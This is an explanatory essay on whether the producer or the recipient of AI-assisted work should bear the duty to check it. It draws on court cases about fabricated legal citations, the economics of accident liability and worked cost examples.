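# Who should bear the duty to verify AI output: its producer or its recipient?

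## What does it mean to verify AI output, and who are its producer and its recipient?

Verifying AI output means checking text, code or other work made with an artificial intelligence system against something outside that work, such as the source it cites, a test it has to pass or a program that checks proofs. This is necessary because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes false. For example, they can produce a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a court case, paper or other source that does not exist. Someone can look for such errors before the work goes out or when it arrives. Courts, journals, financial auditors and software projects have long had different rules about whose job that is. The same question now comes up between AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and often pass their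 results to one another.

### The path of one citation

In an opinion of May 5, 2026, available on FindLaw as *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, the Supreme Court of Georgia described how it came to receive a citation to a Georgia Court of Appeals decision that appears not to exist, "Bryant v. State, 268 Ga. App. 362 (2004)." A prosecutor had used AI software to draft briefs opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, and had not checked the citations. The State's papers therefore cited Bryant. The prosecutor also used the software to draft the order denying Payne's motion, and in September 2025 the trial judge issued an order, largely the prosecutor's work, that cited Bryant too.

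Payne's lawyer on appeal did not notice the false citations. According to Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'*, he apologised to the justices and told them, "I sometimes don't read all the cases cited in my opponent's brief". The problem emerged at the hearing in March 2026, when the Chief Justice told the prosecutor that the order cited at least five cases that did not exist.

Court decisions are themselves cited as sources, so an error in one can spread further. In 2023 a federal judge in New York attached a fabricated decision to an opinion as a cautionary example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first loaded the fabricated decision's full text, with links to more fake cases, and removed it within days. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake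 quotes* describes a different faulty opinion, which lawyers in a separate lawsuit had already cited as authority.

The producer is the person, organisation or AI agent that presents work as fit to rely on, whoever or whatever drafted it. The recipient receives the work and may act on it. The supplier is the company that provides the AI model or tool. A gatekeeper is a third party, such as a judge, a journal or a package registry (a public store of ready-made software), that decides whether work passes from producer to recipients. For the State's brief, the prosecutor was the producer, the software's maker was the supplier, and the defence lawyer and the judge were recipients. The judge was also a gatekeeper, because a party's draft could become a court order only if the judge signed it.

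Producer and recipient are roles in a handoff, the point at which work passes from one party to the next, so one person can be a recipient in one handoff and a producer in another. The prosecutor received the software's text and produced the brief made from it. The judge received a draft and produced an order by signing it. An AI agent that passes its findings to another agent as finished work is a producer in the same sense.

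### What counts as a check

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees about good and bad practice with AI-assisted work they receive from colleagues. The employees said that reading the work through was not enough to verify it. Verifying meant comparing its claims with sources and data, or running and testing the technical parts.

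Asking the model again is not verification either, unless the model looks something up. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The filing still contained seven false or distorted quotations, and the judge imposed a $1,000 fine.

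One experiment suggests that looking things up helps AI models find more errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI models look for them. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors when it worked from the excerpt alone, and 84.4% when it could search a case-law database and the web. In the second set-up, the model also kept a running record of what it had checked, so searching may not account for the whole gain.

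### Who can check, who must, and who pays

The word "responsible" covers several things that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took apart using the story of a drunken sea captain. *Hart on Responsibility* lists his four senses: role, causation, liability and capacity. The captain's post made him responsible for the ship, but that is a different matter from whether he caused its loss, whether he was of sound mind, and whether a court could punish him. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) carries most of this scheme over to AI systems. For checking, the useful distinctions are between the party who is able to check, the party who is obliged to, and the party who pays if nobody does. (Hart's "capacity" meant understanding and self-control. The ability to check a citation also takes time and access to the source.)

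A duty to verify is an obligation to check, backed by a consequence for whoever fails to do so. In Payne's case, the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge could all have looked Bryant up. The rules of Georgia's Supreme Court require parties and their lawyers to check their own filings, and the court enforced that duty against the prosecutor by suspending her from practising before it for six months. It also admonished the District Attorney's office. The court "strongly encourage[d]" trial judges to review draft orders carefully but attached no penalty, so under this definition it gave them advice rather than a duty.

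The mistakes also affected people who were not at fault. The justices complained that the matter had taken time from the appeal, and they sent the case back for a new order, so Payne must wait longer for a ruling on the merits. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) points to another case, in which a litigant missed an error and the court held that the litigant had forfeited the objection that a ruling relied on fictional cases.

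People also differ in their ability to check citations. Liu and colleagues note that people without a lawyer rarely have access to commercial legal databases, which can charge up to $100 a query. Canada has a free public database that covers all its courts, so one tribunal there could describe the same check as a simple search. Fining people who cannot access the sources does little to get citations checked.

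The mismatch is different for AI agents because a developer can give an agent search tools and instruct it to check, but a fine or a suspension does not work as a penalty for it. The consequence therefore has to fall on a person or organisation. Many of the Microsoft employees took a similar view. Of the reasons they gave about ownership and related qualities in an AI co-worker, 59% were that accountability had to stay with humans.

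### Why AI sharpens an old question

Made-up citations are older than language models; a federal court in Puerto Rico dealt with one in 2009. The biggest change is that drafting has become easy while checking has not. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, adds that every reader who wants to verify a paper has to repeat the work of checking it. Checking is still hard partly because a person who drafts an argument thinks it through while writing, whereas someone checking a machine's draft has to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards, as *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out.

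The errors are also hard to spot by eye. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched bibliographic databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers and measured how far the share without a match had risen since language models came into wide use. When the invented references named real researchers, these tended to be established ones, with 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references, and a familiar name might reassure a reader. Many papers contained a few invented references and hardly any contained mostly invented ones, which makes spot checks less effective. If one of a paper's fifty references is fabricated, a reader who looks up five at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

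Recipients could once judge the care behind a document by the effort that had visibly gone into it. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, call this the evidentiary function of writing: a carefully tailored letter is evidence of interest because an indifferent person would not have bothered to write it. They argue that AI weakens such evidence even in documents written without it, because readers can no longer tell which those are.

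In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Publication is a rough measure of quality, and the data end in June 2024, well before today's models.

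*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found a similar reversal in applications on an online job platform. Before language models, applicants who put in more effort sent employers stronger signals, but among applications written with the platform's AI tool, more effort went with weaker signals. The link between effort and signal strength also weakened for applications written without that tool, as Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour's argument would predict, although some of those applicants may have used a chatbot elsewhere.

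### Errors that are easy and hard to check

Finding an error can take anything from one search to an afternoon of reading. Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five kinds. The table lists them roughly by how much work they take to check, with the share of each kind that GPT-5 found when it could search.

| Kind of error | What the checker has to do | Share GPT-5 found |
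|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Look up the reference | over 80% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | Look up the reference and compare names | over 80% |
| The quoted words are not in the source | Get the text and search it | 95.2% |
| The page number is wrong | Get an edition with the official page numbers | 52.8% |
| The source does not support the claim | Read the source and judge what it holds | 83.2% |

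The model's scores do not track how much effort each check takes. It did poorly on page numbers, mostly because free databases often lack them, and well on misquotations, because software is good at comparing strings of words. Its score on unsupported claims warrants some caution because the researchers created many of these errors by altering a correct statement, which may make them easier to find than a lawyer's overstatement, and because weaker models found only about half.

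Even looking up whether a source exists can mislead. The test contained 132 genuine citations that a search of the free database CourtListener did not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as errors, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5. It is also becoming easier to mistake a fake citation for a real one. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of non-existent papers have entries in Google Scholar, which many researchers would use to check them.

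The same authors think real sources that do not support the claim they are cited for are more common than invented ones, and harder to detect. A checker who only confirms that each source exists will miss them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account of a November 2026 Delaware ruling, describes a lawyer who removed fabricated quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place.

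### Counting what a check finds

A check's catch rate is the share of a document's errors that it finds, and its escape rate is the share it misses. If a document contains 100 errors and a check finds 80 of them, the catch rate is 80% and the escape rate is 20%.

Neither number measures false alarms. In the search set-up, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one, so a person would have had to check and dismiss the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the company's Claude Code agent, caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one.

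Outside experiments with planted errors, the total number of errors is usually unknown. The Georgia justices first asked the prosecutor about nine bad citations in the trial judge's order. The prosecutor later listed further errors, including Bryant, as a case that did not support its point, and the court then found that Bryant seemed not to exist. The justices also found another misused case in the order that was on neither list. If the court had found only the first nine when it asked, it had caught at most nine of eleven errors, about 82%, and any undiscovered error would lower that rate.

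Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that held 1,455 decisions in May 2026, counts only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Nobody can therefore use it to work out what share of errors courts catch in general.

### Four ways to divide the duty

The duty can rest on the producer alone. Most of the Microsoft employees who answered (630, or 63.6%) leaned this way, treating reading and verifying AI-assisted work as the minimum a sender should do before passing it on. But the question asked them to think as recipients, and people may well prefer that someone else do the checking.

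The duty to verify can rest on the recipient alone, who then has to check the work before acting on it. A sender who adds "please verify" is trying to arrange this, and Choudhuri and colleagues found that recipients resent the note as a written transfer of the duty.

The producer and the recipient can both have a duty to verify AI output. They may have to look for the same errors, or the producer may be responsible for every source while the recipient checks only the points that affect its own decision. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026) reports that Georgia's Chief Justice said false citations do fairly little harm as long as judges read the cases put before them. He seemed to have a second check in mind.

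A gatekeeper can also check once on behalf of everyone who reads the work later, which spares them much repeated work, provided the gatekeeper looks for the relevant errors. The moderators of arXiv, a large preprint site, do not systematically audit reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past them. A gatekeeper that lets an error through can also make it more convincing. Once the trial judge had signed the order, a later reader would have found Bryant in a court ruling, not just in a prosecutor's citation.

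## On what grounds can the duty be put on one side?

Most arguments for putting the duty on one side are about cost. Lawyers and economists developed them for road accidents, pollution and defective goods, where more than one party could often have prevented the harm, as with a faulty document. According to *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment*, a law-review essay, people once thought the only economic question about accidents was how best to compensate the victims. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase changed that view in the 1960s.

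### The cheapest cost avoider

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Calabresi and Melamed wanted rules that minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. They argued that, for accidents, this suggests putting the costs on whoever "can most cheaply avoid them", a party lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. A lawyer who cites a case can look it up, or drop it, before anyone else sees the brief, so the producer is usually the cheapest cost avoider for a fabricated citation.

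This rule rests on a more general one. When nobody is sure whether an activity is worth its risks, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party "best located" to weigh its benefits against its risks. In a road accident, the same driver may fit both rules. With AI-assisted work, the rules can point to different people, because the producer may be able to check the output with the least effort while only the recipient knows what depends on the answer.

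When nobody knows who the cheapest cost avoider is, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily strike a bargain with the party that turns out to be better placed to avoid it. A company that uses an AI tool has a contract with the supplier and often another with its customer, so it can pay either of them to check, while a judge reading a brief has no such contracts. This is a reason to start with the producer when in doubt.

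If bargaining took no effort or money, placing the duty on either side would lead to an efficient result, since recipients could pay the producer to check whenever that was worthwhile. But twenty strangers who read the same report will find it hard to agree on a payment, and each would rather the others paid. Calabresi and Melamed also accepted grounds other than efficiency, such as a fair distribution of wealth. A court might on that ground require less checking from a litigant who cannot afford a legal database.

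### The Hand formula

Under the Hand formula, a court considers one party at a time and decides whether a precaution was worth taking. The American judge Learned Hand (1947) set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case about a barge that sank with its cargo of flour in New York Harbor. A tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines badly, and the barge drifted into a tanker and sprang a leak. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called for help from nearby tugs, which had pumps.

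Under Hand's test, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. If a check costs 15 and would remove a 5% chance of losing 1,000, the party should check, because the expected loss is 50.

Hand applied this test to the barge's owner, which had suffered from the crew's poor work much as a recipient suffers from a producer's. He wrote that the owner should have expected that, in a busy harbour, "the work might not be done with adequate care". The owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking, and the companies responsible for the tug bore the rest. The owner bore none of the damage from the collision, which the attendant could not have prevented.

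The formula becomes ambiguous when both sides could have acted. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, give an example with an expected loss of 100. The injurer could eliminate it for 60, and the victim could halve it for 40. Neither does anything. If the court takes the injurer's inaction as given, the victim should have spent 40 to save 50, so both are negligent. If the court assumes that the injurer would have behaved efficiently and spent the 60, the victim's 40 would have prevented no further loss, so only the injurer is negligent.

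Feldman and Kim argue that Hand must have reasoned in the first way, since he found both sides at fault. The standard economic model, which they trace to Brown's 1973 work, uses the second. For AI output, the choice between them determines whether a recipient may assume that the producer has done its job. Under Hand's approach, a lawyer who knows that opponents file fabricated citations cannot assume that they have checked them.

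Both ideas are hard for courts to apply. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Professor Rizzo's argument that judges cannot identify the cheapest cost avoider while technology keeps changing. He prefers strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Calabresi and Hirschoff, in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), also preferred strict liability to the Hand test, but they used the cheapest cost avoider to decide who should be liable. Rizzo's point has some force here, because an AI model that can search case law makes checking cheaper for opponents and judges as well as for the lawyer who files. The party who can check most cheaply may therefore change within a few years.

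### A worked example

In the model that goes back to Brown, the best arrangement minimizes the total of what the producer and the recipient each spend on precautions, plus the remaining expected loss.

A document has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. Twenty recipients rely on it, and each loses 1,000 if it is wrong. The producer's check costs 10 and catches 80% of errors. Each recipient's check costs 15 and catches 60%.

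With no check, the expected loss is 5% of 20,000, or 1,000. If only the producer checks, the check costs 10 and a fifth of the loss remains, so the total is 10 + 200 = 210. If only the recipients check, their checks cost 300 altogether and two-fifths of the loss remains, so the total is 300 + 400 = 700. If everyone checks, the checks cost 310 and 8% of the loss remains, because 20% of 40% of errors escape, so the total is 310 + 80 = 390.

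| Who checks | Total cost if each recipient can lose 1,000 | Total cost if each recipient can lose 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Producer only | 210 | 1,010 |
| Recipients only | 700 | 2,300 |
| Producer and recipients | 390 | 710 |

Once the producer has checked the output, further checks by recipients are wasteful if they stand to lose less than 2,500 each from an error, and worthwhile if they stand to lose more.

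The figures for checking by both sides assume the checks are independent, meaning recipients catch 60% of the errors the producer missed, just as they would catch 60% of all errors. This is optimistic, because second checks often miss the same errors as first ones. With losses of 5,000, the recipients' checks are worth their cost only if they catch at least 30% of the errors the producer missed. If they catch none, checking by both sides costs 1,310, which is more than checking by the producer alone. The example also ignores false alarms and the cost of correcting an error.

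### One check or twenty

The strongest reason to give the producer the duty in this example is the number of recipients. Suppose the producer's check cost 150, ten times as much as a recipient's. With one recipient who could lose 1,000, the total cost would be 160 if the producer checked and 35 if the recipient did. With twenty such recipients, it would be 350 if the producer checked and 700 if each recipient did. An expensive check by the producer can be worthwhile because nobody has to repeat it.

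Ma makes this argument about scientific papers and adds that authors can also make checking easier for everyone else. An author has in mind a structure of claims, the evidence for each and the assumptions behind them, but loses much of it when writing it as prose, so readers have to rebuild it. Ma proposes that authors publish the structure alongside the paper. If this cost the producer in the example 50 and cut each recipient's check from 15 to 5, the total with losses of 5,000 would fall from 710 to 560. The proposal assumes that the author has such a structure, which may not be true if an AI system wrote the argument.

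Recipients also often cannot tell whether anyone has checked the output. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, shows why this matters with the example of food poisoning at restaurants. If diners knew how risky each restaurant was, they would avoid the dirty ones, and restaurants would keep clean even without legal liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so no restaurant has a reason to spend more. AI-assisted work resembles the second case when careful and careless documents look alike. Shavell notes that customers who know they cannot judge the risk might insist on a guarantee, which amounts to making the seller strictly liable.

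### Who knows the stakes

The case for the recipient starts with the different uses people make of the same document. In the worked example, suppose that nineteen readers stand to lose 1,000 each, while the twentieth is about to base an investment on the document and could lose 100,000. After the producer's check, a further check would cost each reader 15 and save, on average, 6 for each of the nineteen and 600 for the investor. The total cost is lowest, at 615, if the producer and the investor check and everybody else relies on the producer. Without the investor's check, it would be 1,200.

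The producer cannot arrange this alone, because it may not know that the investor exists. Requiring every recipient to check would waste nineteen people's time. Calabresi and Melamed's phrase "best located" fits the investor, at least for deciding whether a second check is worthwhile.

This argument is weaker when recipients can tell the producer what the work is for. Once a client explains that a merger depends on a memo, the producer also knows the stakes and can check more thoroughly. Knowing the stakes also does not help a recipient who has no access to the sources. Shavell makes a similar point about surgery. A patient knows the stakes and could hire a second surgeon to watch the first, but the price would be too high to make it worthwhile.

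### Rules that make both sides careful

A negligence rule makes a party pay only if it failed to take due care. It works well in the worked example, provided a court can find out whether the producer checked. With losses of 5,000, the producer checks, because skipping a check that costs 10 and prevents 4,000 of expected loss would make it liable. The recipients bear the remaining losses, so each of them also checks, spending 15 to save 30. The total is 710, the lowest in the table. With losses of 1,000, the recipients rely on the producer and the total is 210, again the lowest.

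Shavell identifies a weakness in this rule: it does not limit quantity. Drivers who take due care do not pay for the accidents that still happen, so they drive too much. Likewise, a producer that has checked its work does not pay for the errors it missed. With losses of 1,000, each document still carries an expected loss of 200 after the producer's check. A producer that gains 50 by sending the document will send it even if it is of no use to anyone else. This flaw matters more now that AI has made documents so cheap to write.

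Strict liability discourages producers from sending too much, because they pay for every error. But recipients who expect full compensation have no reason to check. With losses of 5,000, the total would be 1,010 instead of 710. A court can give recipients a reason to check by refusing compensation to those who were careless, but careful recipients then bear no losses and rely on more documents than they should. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can get everything right, since that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The choice depends on whether it is more important to limit what producers send or what recipients rely on.

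Courts generally reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, so it would seem not to apply to writing with AI. Shavell (2018) argues in *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* that this restriction is a mistake.

Compensation also has limits. It can make up for a bad investment, but it is a poor substitute for the time a prisoner spends waiting for a new ruling. In such cases, preventing the error matters more than who pays for it afterwards.

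### Free riding

A party free-rides when it leaves a cost to someone else and still enjoys the benefit. With losses of 1,000, a recipient's check is worth 30 if the producer has not checked and 6 if it has. The check costs 15, so a recipient who believes the producer checked will skip it. If the producer also skipped its check because it was counting on twenty recipients to check carefully, nobody checks and the expected cost is 1,000.

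Recipients can also leave the checking to one another. Suppose that the producer does not check and that any recipient who finds an error tells the other nineteen. The first recipient to check spends 15 and gains 30. This reduces the chance of an undiscovered error to 2%, so a second recipient would gain only 12, which is less than the 15 spent on checking, and does not check. The total is 415. Five independent checks would reduce the total to about 85, but no recipient has a reason to do the later ones. Each would also prefer somebody else to do the first.

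These failures depend partly on mistaken beliefs or on recipients ignoring one another's losses. Feldman and Kim show that two sides can both neglect to act even when they know all the costs and will have to pay for the result. Under the rule that applied to the barge, two negligent parties split the loss equally. In a simple case of their model, the expected loss is 100, and the producer could prevent it for 60 or the recipient for 70. If neither acts, each expects to pay 50, which is less than either would spend on a check. Both therefore do nothing, and together they expect to lose 100 when spending 60 would have prevented the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone.

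Making both sides liable can lead to less checking than making only one liable. If the producer had to pay the full loss of 100, it would spend the 60 needed to check the output. A shared duty avoids this problem if each side has its own task and is liable only for that task.

### Bearing only part of the harm

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to companies that put AI agents to work. In their model each company pays for all of its own checking. The benefits are spread more widely, because checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use. The company also bears only a fraction of the harm that unchecked work does to society. If that fraction is θ, the company goes on checking until:

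marginal cost of checking = θ × marginal harm avoided

The best level of checking for society is the one a company would choose if it bore all the harm (θ = 1). Each additional unit of checking costs more than the last, so a company with a θ below 1 stops too early. If marginal cost rises in proportion to effort and the marginal harm avoided stays constant, a company that bears a fifth of the harm does a fifth of the checking it should. When θ is zero, it does none. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, both of which raise θ.

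How much this matters depends on the check. In the worked example, with losses of 1,000, the producer spends 10 to prevent 800 of expected loss, so it would check even if it bore only 2% of the harm. Suppose a deeper check would cost another 100 and cut the escape rate from 20% to 5%, preventing a further 150 of loss. The deeper check is worth doing, but a producer that bears half the harm would save only 75 and would skip it. Similarly, weak liability may lead a lawyer to check that a case exists but not to read it.

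The model caps θ at 1, but penalties can exceed the harm done, so a lawyer who risks suspension over one false citation may check more than is efficient. The shared benefits also vary. A company that builds a better testing tool may help others, but looking up one citation in a brief does little for anyone else's brief.

The model also has a technical problem. It assumes so many companies that no single one affects the total amount of checking, yet its formula treats each company's effort as if it did. Under that assumption, strictly selfish companies would do no checking, whatever the value of θ. Catalini and colleagues describe this part of the paper as a sketch and have left the full treatment for a later version. The simpler claim, that people do too little of something when they bear the full burden and get only part of the benefit, does not depend on this part.

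Their broader claim is that human time limits how much an economy can verify. This is partly a matter of definition, because they count only checks that still need people as verification. Once software can perform a check, such as running a test on a program, they call it execution. If software compared quotations with their sources, that would count as execution too.

### Delegating without checking

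A duty on the producer also has to work inside the producer's organisation, where an employee decides whether to use AI and how carefully to check its output. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who weighs the chance of success against effort. The employee can do the task manually, give it to AI and accept the result, or give it to AI and check the result. If a check finds an error, the employee redoes the task.

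In the paper's main numerical example, the employee succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Success is worth 14 more to the employee than failure, so working by hand is worth 10% of 14, or 1.4, more than accepting the AI's answer unchecked. An employee who is poor at spotting AI errors will therefore do the task by hand if avoiding the effort is worth 1.39 to them, and delegate it without checking if avoiding the effort is worth 1.41. This difference of 0.02 between two employees lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%.

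Better AI can make this worse. If the system's success rate rises to 70%, the threshold falls from 1.4 to 0.7. Employees whose effort costs 1 now stop working by hand, and their success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

Skill at checking can also change behaviour suddenly. With the same numbers, an employee with an effort cost of 1 works by hand until that skill reaches a certain level, then switches to AI and checks its work fairly hard. At the switch, the success rate falls from 75% to about 74%, because the checks miss most of the AI's errors. The change is gradual only among employees who already delegate. Once they are skilled enough for checking to be worthwhile, their checking effort rises from zero as their skill grows.

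The sudden jumps come from assuming that the benefit of delegating rises in a straight line, so that employees delegate everything or nothing. Huang and colleagues also try a version in which each additional bit of delegation brings less net benefit than the last. Some employees then delegate only part of their work and the change becomes gradual, although employees who are weak at checking can still delegate too much. The model leaves out false alarms, which would make checking more work and presumably lead more employees to skip it.

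Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, which they do not present as a test. The clinician was fully correct on 44.7% of cases without AI and 39.5% with it, and took about a third less time with it. This fits the pattern of quicker and slightly worse work, but the difference in accuracy is two cases.

In the model, more employees check the work they delegate if their employer can observe the checking and pays for it. If the employer rewards only results, employees compare their effort with their own share of the benefit, which is usually smaller than the employer's.

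## How do courts divide the duty among the lawyer who files, the opponent and the judge?

Courts put the duty to verify first on whoever signs a filing, because that person can usually prevent errors most easily. Since 2025, some American courts have also expected opponents to check the filings they receive, and a few have refused legal fees or rejected an argument when the opponent did not check. Judges also check filings, but they face few consequences if they miss an error.

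### The person who signs

In American federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires whoever signs a brief, whether a lawyer or a party without one, to certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their case. A court can punish a signer who made no reasonable inquiry, even if they honestly believed the brief. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, a template for the states' rules on lawyers' conduct, forbids knowingly making a false statement to a court. A lawyer who files a fabricated citation without looking it up can therefore break Rule 11 without breaking Rule 3.3, unless they later learn the truth and fail to correct it. Rule 11 applies to lawyers, law firms and parties, so any liability for the AI's supplier must come from other law.

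The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline. As Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. One had done the research, and the other had signed the brief without checking it. The airline's lawyers, who received the brief, caught the error and reported that they could not find the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, and wrote that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'", a phrase from Rule 11.

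*Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) sets out the position of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states. Two lawyers had filed briefs in three linked appeals about a city's fireworks show. The judges found over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, not counting possible typing errors. They ordered the lawyers to supply copies of every case they had cited, say who had written the briefs and whether they had used AI, and explain how they had checked the citations. The lawyers refused and called the order void.

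The court made the lawyers pay the other side's legal fees for all three appeals and twice its costs, fined each of them $15,000, and sent the opinion to the chief judge for possible discipline. It set the fines at $15,000 partly because smaller ones had not stopped such cases. The lawyers' defiance and earlier discipline also counted against them, so $15,000 is not the usual fine for fake citations alone. The rule on frivolous appeals allows only costs and fees, so the court had to impose the fines under its inherent power, which required it to find bad faith.

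According to Bush, a single fake case can justify a sanction, even if real cases support the same point. The court never established whether the lawyers had used AI, and it did not need to, because it held that no lawyer should file a citation from any source without personally reading and verifying it. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* highlights the court's further holding that a court may ask lawyers about their use of AI and their citation checks without breaching the confidentiality of their work for clients. This matters because a negligence rule works only if a court can find out whether the producer checked.

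The judges had to verify every citation individually to decide on the sanction. Because they no longer trusted the two lawyers, they wrote in the opinion that they would now have to do the same with everything the lawyers filed.

### Co-signers, local counsel and certificates

Several lawyers often sign one brief, and each may assume that another has checked it. Courts do not accept this as an excuse. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming imposed a $3,000 fine on the lawyer who had drafted a filing with AI and $1,000 fines on each of two colleagues whose signatures it carried. One of the two was local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the local court who appears alongside a firm from elsewhere.

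Blaming a junior does not excuse a lawyer either. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an Arizona employment case, *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, in which the lawyers said a law clerk had filed an earlier draft by mistake. The court replied that lawyers must review their subordinates' work before filing it. Bush was concerned about the reverse problem, in which a ghostwriter writes the brief and leaves someone else to sign it and take the blame.

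Relying on somebody else's work can still be reasonable. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California case in Charlotin's database, a non-existent citation came from Bloomberg Law, a commercial legal research service. The court refused to impose sanctions because the lawyer had not acted recklessly or in bad faith. It is unclear how far this protection extends now that such services have AI features. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before they answer. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer who knows those figures has a weaker excuse for not checking the output.

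Some courts now require filers to state in writing that they have checked their filings. UNC Law Library mentions new court rules, apparently Florida's, that require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". In *Williams v. Honl*, the Oregon Court of Appeals let lawyers replace a faulty brief but required a special certification if the same lawyer submitted the new one.

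A certificate formally adds little to Rule 11, since a lawyer who signs a brief already vouches for the law in it, but it does make excuses harder. A lawyer who certifies that every case exists without checking has made a false statement about their own conduct and can hardly claim not to have known it was false. It is less clear how the certificate applies to a real case that does not support the argument, because a lawyer could argue that the case is "accurately cited" if its name and page number are right.

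### Four chatbots and one brief

The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) arose from a dispute over a leasing agent's pay. In the agent's opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so someone who checked only whether each case existed would have found no problem with most of them.

Mixon, the court's managing attorney, adds in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the agent's lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and then run the result through Claude, Gemini and Grok. Mixon concludes that AI cannot verify AI. That conclusion is too broad, given how many planted errors GPT-5 found in Liu and colleagues' experiment when it could search case law.

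It is also doubtful that the lawyer asked the other chatbots to look for invented quotations. Daily Journal's *State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations* quotes him as saying he had not known that hallucinations existed. He said that before filing he "looked at the format, not the content".

The court believed him but did not excuse him, because the press had covered the problem for years and the State Bar had published guidance in November 2023 that told lawyers to validate AI output. He also argued that the law in his brief was sound even where the citations were wrong. The court disagreed, and said that finding authority for his arguments was his job rather than the court's. It fined him $10,000, which it called a conservative sum because he had acted unintentionally and shown remorse. The money went to the court to make up for the time its staff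 and judges had lost.

### What courts expect of the opponent

The leasing agent's opponents also asked for their legal fees, but the court awarded them only their ordinary appeal costs. It refused the fees because their lawyers had not alerted it to the fabricated quotations, and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's order, and because they had not submitted a statement of their fees. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) takes the ruling to mean that looking for an opponent's fake citations is best practice and financial self-defence. The ruling does create that incentive, but the court announced no general duty, and it might have refused the fees for the missing statement alone.

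According to LawNext, a legal news site, lawyers could fairly safely assume before generative AI that the cases an opponent cited existed, though they still had to check whether the cases said what the opponent claimed. The new decisions weaken the assumption that cited cases exist, in line with Hand's approach to the barge owner.

Barago collected decisions on fees, and they follow a pattern.

| Case | Who raised the errors | What the court did about fees |
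|---|---|---|
| *Williams v. Honl* (Oregon) | The opponent | Awarded the opponent just over $8,000 |
| *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners* (Arizona) | The opponent | Awarded fees for finding the errors and seeking sanctions |
| *Support Community v. MPH International* (California) | The opponent | Awarded fees for work on the errors |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (New York) | A co-defendant | Allowed the co-defendant to apply for fees |
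| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (New York) | Two of the defendants | Refused fees to a third defendant, who had not mentioned the errors |
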